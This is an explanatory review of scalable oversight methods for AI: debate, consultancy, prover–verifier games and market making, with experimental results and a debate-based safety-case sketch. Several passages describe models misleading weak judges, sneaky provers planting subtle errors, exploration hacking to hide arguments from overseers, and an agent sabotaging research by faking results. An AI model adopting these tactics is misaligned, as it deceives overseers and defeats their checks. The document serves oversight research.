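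They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. Let p_true be the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false the probability the judge gives to a wrong answer after a model has argued for that. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. The table compares three invented judges, assuming that the model defends the correct answer 90% of the time and the judge picks whichever answer seems more likely.

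| p_true | p_false | Judge's accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 90% | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 1.39 |

The first two judges are equally accurate, but only the second gives the model any reason to be honest. When identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge sees the same debate whichever side is considered, so the new measure amounts to judge accuracy. In consultancy, the new measure and judge accuracy can differ widely. Earlier studies that compared the two protocols by judge accuracy therefore used a measure that suits debate but not consultancy.

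Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some of them with a calculator. Debate did best. Consultancy did worse than both letting the judge answer alone and showing it a single argument with no chance to ask questions. The researchers suggest that the conversation gave the consultant more opportunity to mislead the judge.

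In the prover–verifier games that Kirchner and colleagues ran with language models, the verifier also reads one solution and asks no questions, so a single argument resembles those games more closely than consultancy does. But the experiment was a small demonstration with one weak judge. It also assumes that models told to defend a wrong answer behave as a truly dishonest model would.

Training may explain why these results differ from Hammond and Adam-Day's. Asking questions helped verifiers that had learned how to ask them and seems to have harmed one that had not, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure that training is the reason.

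### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues had a model defend its own solution in both protocols. In debate, a copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or object, so neither side was forced to defend a wrong answer. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

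They measured the judge by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect, an F1 score compares the answers the judge labelled properly with its mistakes:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375, the average of 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. A judge who accepts 50 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones is 75% accurate and has a macro-F1 of about 0.73.

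The table shows how many points debate added, where a point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last two columns cover a sample of cases where the judge's verdict was right, and show how often the judge did its own checking instead of summarising what the models said.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
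| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct answers as before. In Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, by contrast, debate made the verifier reject too often. One likely reason is that Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a good solution, while Hammond and Adam-Day always had one debater argue for rejection.

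The gains may be smaller than those in the table. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for that pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might also shrink.

The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because it used more computation. On the code problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate. The second consultant gave the judge more arguments for accepting but no independent check.

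### What separated the pairings

For debate to work, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone, so it had little to add. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage is not enough to make debate work.

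The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case where this worked in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The task was to build a tree, a branching network with a single root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1. With three points, the smallest total is 5, because the root's subtree has size 3 and the two leaves have size 1 each. The proposed program only checked whether s was less than n, so it wrongly treated a total of 3 as possible for three points.

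Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge worked through that input and rejected the program, without needing to solve the problem itself.

In another case, with gpt-oss-20B as judge, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrote that the program handled 0 as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The program contained no such case, and tracing its few lines would have shown that it printed 4 for that input.

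Both of these conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. But the three successful pairings also used the most capable models, and with only five pairings it is hard to separate the two conditions from each other or from general ability. The explanation is plausible, but a developer would have to test it on their own models and tasks.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that a judge shown only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The 2024 study also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from a single independent critique, and the long exchanges central to the theory have shown little value so far. However, neither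 study trained its debaters, and training might teach models to use replies better.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared debate and consultancy with both people and models as judges. People became more accurate after reading a debate, as described earlier, but not after consultancy:

| Protocol | People's accuracy before | People's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
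| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

This is the weak form of consultancy because the answers were assigned at random, so the consultant defended a false statement in half of the conversations. The people who read debates also started with lower accuracy, which gave them more room to improve, and the two groups ended only about nine points apart. The study is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence about how much better it works than consultancy.

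Among judges given no instruction about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after a debate. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate under both debate and consultancy, and its drop in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, was statistically significant.

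The results may be mixed partly because the topics gave a judge less to check than a program does. A judge can test an objection to a program by working through an input, but a judge reading two conflicting accounts of aviation history has to rely on memory or on how plausible each sounds. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge can verify the critic's claims.

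Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to start with a true or a false belief about the general topic. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to reinforce whichever belief it had, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with true beliefs and raising it from 11% to 21% for those with false ones. A judge who hears both sides can side with the debater it already agrees with, while a single consultant may talk it out of a true belief as well as a false one. But debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief.

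Groups of people did better than individuals. By majority vote, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Voting did not significantly help groups of models, and larger groups were no better than small ones.

Discussion among copies of one model could favour the wrong answer. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of groups of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. A developer replacing a single judge with a panel would therefore do better to use different models than copies of the same one.

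### Comparing trained systems

No published study appears to have trained both a standard prover–verifier game and a standard debate on the same task with equal computation. Hammond and Adam-Day come closest, but they trained their debate judge on labels, as they did the other verifiers, and two debaters write more text per round than one prover does.

In the closest newer experiment, Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with and without a critic. They kept the judge fixed in both versions, so the version without a critic was closer to consultancy than to a prover–verifier game. The study therefore doesn't show whether training the judge would have been a better use of the extra computation that debate needed.

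## Are the two approaches rivals or complements?

The two approaches compete for money and staff more than for tasks, because a standard prover–verifier game needs an answer key, while debate is meant mainly for tasks that have none. No experiment shows which makes better use of a fixed budget, so a developer has to compare their costs and assumptions.

### The case for rivalry

Both designs take a lot of compute to train. Kenton and colleagues used only about half of each batch to improve the solver when they trained models to debate, and Kirchner and colleagues retrained both models from their original weights in every round of their game. Both designs also need human work. People have to supply answer keys for a prover–verifier game, while for debate they have to judge the debates or audit a model that does.

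The two designs also differ on whether to retrain the checker. A prover–verifier game retrains it in every round, whereas Kenton and colleagues expect debate to remain useful for longer than repeatedly updating the checker as models improve. If they are right, effort spent on making verifiers more robust will eventually be wasted. But a fixed judge keeps its biases, and their word limit on critiques addresses only one of those biases.

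Finally, each design depends on something the other avoids. In a prover–verifier game, what the verifier learns from labelled tasks has to carry over to unlabelled ones. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this, but they think training on many different subjects could help. Debate needs no labels, but it needs evenly matched debaters and a judge who favours the truth. A developer who trusts one of these assumptions much more than the other has good reason to use only the design that relies on it.

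### Does a single prover remove an assumption?

According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, debate's assumption of a truthful debater gives the verifier a powerful model on its side. Without that model, the verifier has to get help elsewhere.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues get this help from a robust task or a low-degree oracle, and their most efficient protocols also use cryptography. Rewinding still needs a robust task, but it relies on control over the prover's memory instead of cryptography. The checker must also process a description of the whole computation once in advance, which is worthwhile only if it will check many inputs. In the trained games, the help comes from labels.

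Avoiding a second debater therefore replaces one assumption with another. This can still be worthwhile when the new assumption is easier to check. A developer can inspect where a model is able to store notes, and can make some tasks more robust by asking several people each question. It is much harder to find out whether a debater is truthful.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) suggests that single-prover protocols and debates differ partly in who searches for mistakes. The paper is about whether a prover can convince a checker without revealing the confidential information behind its answer, but it also shows that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient can become a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. Presumably the checker plays the opponent's part itself. A person with little time can't do that, so a second debater is still useful for delegating the search.

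### Sneaky solutions as practice for critics

A critic in a debate needs practice at finding subtle mistakes, and a sneaky prover produces them in large numbers, already labelled. A developer could reward the critic for finding these mistakes, then use it in debates. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training critics this way but did not try it.

The closest test is SPC, the game in which Chen and colleagues trained a critic on altered steps. The critic improved on ProcessBench, and its accuracy on PRM800K, another set of human-marked solutions, rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. The researchers also used the critic to check other models' steps as they worked, and the models rewrote any step it rejected. This improved the results of three kinds of model on competition mathematics.

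A critic trained on planted mistakes might learn only what planted mistakes look like. The sneaky generator in SPC begins by choosing one of five predefined types of error, so the critic could miss other types. The ProcessBench result is some evidence against this, because no generator planted the errors in that benchmark. PRM800K is a weaker test, because the critic's initial training examples also came from it.

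Besides finding a mistake, a debater has to convince the judge that it is one. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with labels improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. A better critic won't help much if the judge can't recognise a good objection.

### A debate judge trained on labels

A developer could also train the debate judge the way a prover–verifier game trains its verifier. The judge would learn from debates on labelled problems, the debaters would train against it, and their new debates would become its next training data.

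Hammond and Adam-Day trained their debate judge on labels. Radhakrishnan's earlier project, from 2023, trained both debaters and judges, but accounts of its results disagree. Kirchner and colleagues write that it made the judges more accurate, while Arnesen and colleagues say it did not.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) applies the idea to detecting scam videos. To train the debater, the researchers generate several debates about each video and keep one of those that push a separate model most strongly towards the wrong label. They then split the training videos into two halves, train a debater on each, and have it write debates about the other half. The judge trains on these debates because a debater's arguments about videos it was trained on may differ from its arguments about new ones. For a quarter of the videos, the judge also trains without any debate.

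This combination could produce a judge that ignores the debaters' arguments. If the judge can solve the labelled problems alone, or can tell who is lying from the debaters' style, it will score well without learning to weigh an objection. The weakness would show only on harder problems, where the judge needs the debate. A developer could check for it by holding back some labelled problems that the judge can't solve alone and testing the judge on them.

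### Debaters rewarded for checkable statements

A small verifier could score how easy each debater's statements are to check, and the score could form part of the reward. Suppose v is a debater's share of the judge's votes, c is its score for checkability and c′ is its opponent's. The reward could be

v + λ(c − c′),

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. The two rewards still add up to 1, so neither debater can gain unless the other loses. A critic who says that the search program fails on the list 2, 5, 9 would score well, and one who calls the program "fundamentally unsound" would not.

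The verified quotations in Arnesen and colleagues' short-story debates are a simple version of this idea. Kenton and colleagues want a less restrictive alternative to the word limit on critiques, and a fuller version of the idea might be one.

The danger is that an argument can mislead as a whole even when every statement in it passes the check. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out that a debater might use one term in different senses in different subclaims. For example, a debater might show that a treatment "works", meaning it beats a placebo, then argue that hospitals should switch to any treatment that "works", meaning it beats the current one. A verifier that reads one statement at a time would miss this. A large bonus could also create a legibility tax on criticism, where the critic replaces its most important objection with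 a simpler one that is easier to check.

### Debate verdicts in place of labels

When there is no answer key, a developer could hold a debate about each solution and use the verdict as its label. Running the prover–verifier game as usual on these labels would produce a small verifier that takes less compute to run than a debate and could check every answer a user receives. Kirchner and colleagues suggest other substitutes for labels, such as whether a model's answers agree with one another. Kenton and colleagues use debate verdicts as rewards, without training a verifier on them.

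If the verifier were trained on a debate judge's verdicts instead of true labels, it would learn the judge's biases. A judge who believed any confident critic, for example, would label many correct solutions "incorrect". The verifier would learn to reject such solutions, and the sneaky prover could earn rewards by writing more of them. If the judge also overlooked some kind of mistake, the helpful prover would be rewarded for making it, and the verdicts would not expose the verifier's failure to catch it, as true labels would.

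A few wrong verdicts may do a lot of damage. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who face one problem after another and see only the judge's verdicts, never the right answers. For some tasks, debaters who would make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k when k verdicts are wrong. A good method that learns from ordinary labels, k of them wrong, makes at most about

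k + √(kd) + d

mistakes, ignoring constant factors. With d = 4 and k = 100, that is about 124 mistakes with labels, compared with about 400 with verdicts.

Buhl and colleagues are less worried about random errors, which they expect to cancel out during training, and worry mainly about systematic ones. The two views are compatible, because Lechner and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. A debater that searches for the judge's weak points could bring training closer to this case. Developers should therefore compare a sample of verdicts with answers that experts have carefully checked before using the verdicts as labels.

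### Designs between the two

In the simplest intermediate design, the checker reads a solution and one independent critique, then decides. This is a debate that ends after one objection, or a prover–verifier game with one extra message. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, it did about as well as a full debate. However, the solver can't answer a false objection, and this limitation mattered when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge.

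In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), the prover itself has to judge the critique. A helpful critic points out the error when the prover's solution is wrong, and a misleading critic invents one when it is right. The prover isn't told which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to change its answer. Like a prover–verifier game, this game needs labels, which it uses to choose the critic, but it gives the model practice at responding to criticism.

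The prover and the helpful critic cooperate in this game, an approach with some theoretical support. Lechner and colleagues show that on certain tasks, opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts will teach them most. However, the result assumes that both debaters aim to find the truth, and a developer can't assume that of an untrusted model.

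Kirchner and colleagues suggest a "mind-changing" game for yes-or-no questions, which they compare to a proposal called market making and leave for future work. One prover argues for yes and then for no in the same conversation, each time trying to move the verifier as far as possible toward that answer. The verifier sees the case for both answers, which it doesn't in their standard game, and the developer doesn't need a second debater.

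Evan Hubinger proposed this method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It uses two models, a predictor and an adversary:

1. The predictor forecasts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments.
2. The adversary gives the argument that will move the person furthest from that forecast.
3. The predictor makes a new forecast, and the process repeats until its forecasts stop changing.

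Suppose the predictor gives an 80% chance that a person will accept the faulty search program. The adversary tells the person to search for 9 in the list 2, 5, 9, and the person's confidence falls to 2%. The adversary gains from this change, and the predictor loses because its forecast was poor. In time, the predictor learns to forecast about 2%, and the adversary gains nothing by mentioning the case. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. Hubinger compares the forecast to a market price, which should be stable only when no further argument would change it.

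Both models must optimize only for the current step, because otherwise the adversary could collect more reward by releasing its information gradually. Hubinger thinks developers could verify this requirement more easily than they could verify that a debater optimizes only for the current debate. He also argues that market making takes every persuasive argument into account, whereas a debate presents only the two most convincing positions.

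A commenter on the post objected that market making is weaker than debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument may add only two numbers. In a debate, the two sides can keep halving the list, as in the prime-counting example, so about ten rounds are enough. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claimed total for half the list, so the adversary has to go through about a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves, and he changed the proposal to allow this. This change works for sums because each half is a simpler problem. For questions that don't divide as neatly, the answers might support one another in a circle.

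According to the same comment, a person who no longer changes their mind may still be wrong. Market making, like debate, therefore assumes that the checker favours the truth. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which trade claims at posted prices until the price reflects their collective belief.

### What a safety argument needs beyond the game

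Even if training succeeds, a developer still has to show that the system is safe to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that the system will be safe where the developer plans to use it. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

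The safety case depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent's error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Most debate theory concerns the second claim. Buhl and colleagues base that claim on prover–estimator debate, and it also requires human judgements to be free of large systematic errors.

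The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them. For example, both debaters might avoid a kind of objection to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. One test they suggest is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't exploration hacking. Researchers test prover–verifier games in a similar way, by freezing the verifier and training new attackers, so better methods for one design could help the other.

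To support the third claim, the developer would keep holding debates about the agent's work and retraining the agent on the verdicts. A standard prover–verifier game would be hard to use here because it needs labels, which new research lacks.

The fourth claim depends on the number of bad actions. If the agent takes 2,000 actions between resets and 0.5% of them are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions. That may be acceptable if sabotage takes a hundred bad actions, but not if it takes only one false result. The calculation fails if separate runs of the agent can coordinate. The sketch therefore covers only settings that can tolerate some errors, and Buhl and colleagues say the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

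*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In established safety-critical industries, safety cases guide efforts to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after its development. Buhl and colleagues answer part of this criticism by planning to train the system during use and by treating gaps in the argument as research priorities. But they still start with a training method and look for a setting in which it would be safe enough.

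### Which conditions favour which design

| | Prover–verifier game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reliable labels on tasks similar to the real ones | No labels |
| Length of the argument | Short enough for the checker to read in full | Long, with flaws that a strong model can find |
| Checker | A small model that the developer can retrain | A person or capable model that can test an objection |
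| Use | Checking each answer cheaply after training | Training, and occasional audits afterwards |

Many projects will not fit either approach exactly. A developer with labels for only some tasks could use them to train a judge or check its verdicts, and hold debates on the rest. The decoupled game in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* leaves its solver unchanged, so the solver could come from debate training, though the translator and verifier would still need labels.

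The evidence for debate is stronger when the checkers are humans than when they are weak models. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading debates, even though the debaters were told that winning was their main objective and that they could not concede. But people can't read a debate about every answer they receive, so much of the checking after training will involve one person and one model.

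*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses this situation as a series of small checks, in which the reviewer rejects a claim that fails any check. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the reviewer wrongly fails a true claim in 5% of checks. After five checks, a false claim survives 3% of the time and a true one 77%. After ten, the figures are 0.1% and 60%. Extra checks therefore reject more false claims but also more true ones, and a tired reviewer will make more mistakes.

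Both kinds of training could help this reviewer. A prover trained for legibility could make each check easier, and a critic trained by debate could suggest where to look. But the reviewer should still choose some checks at random, since an untrusted critic could steer them away from a flaw.
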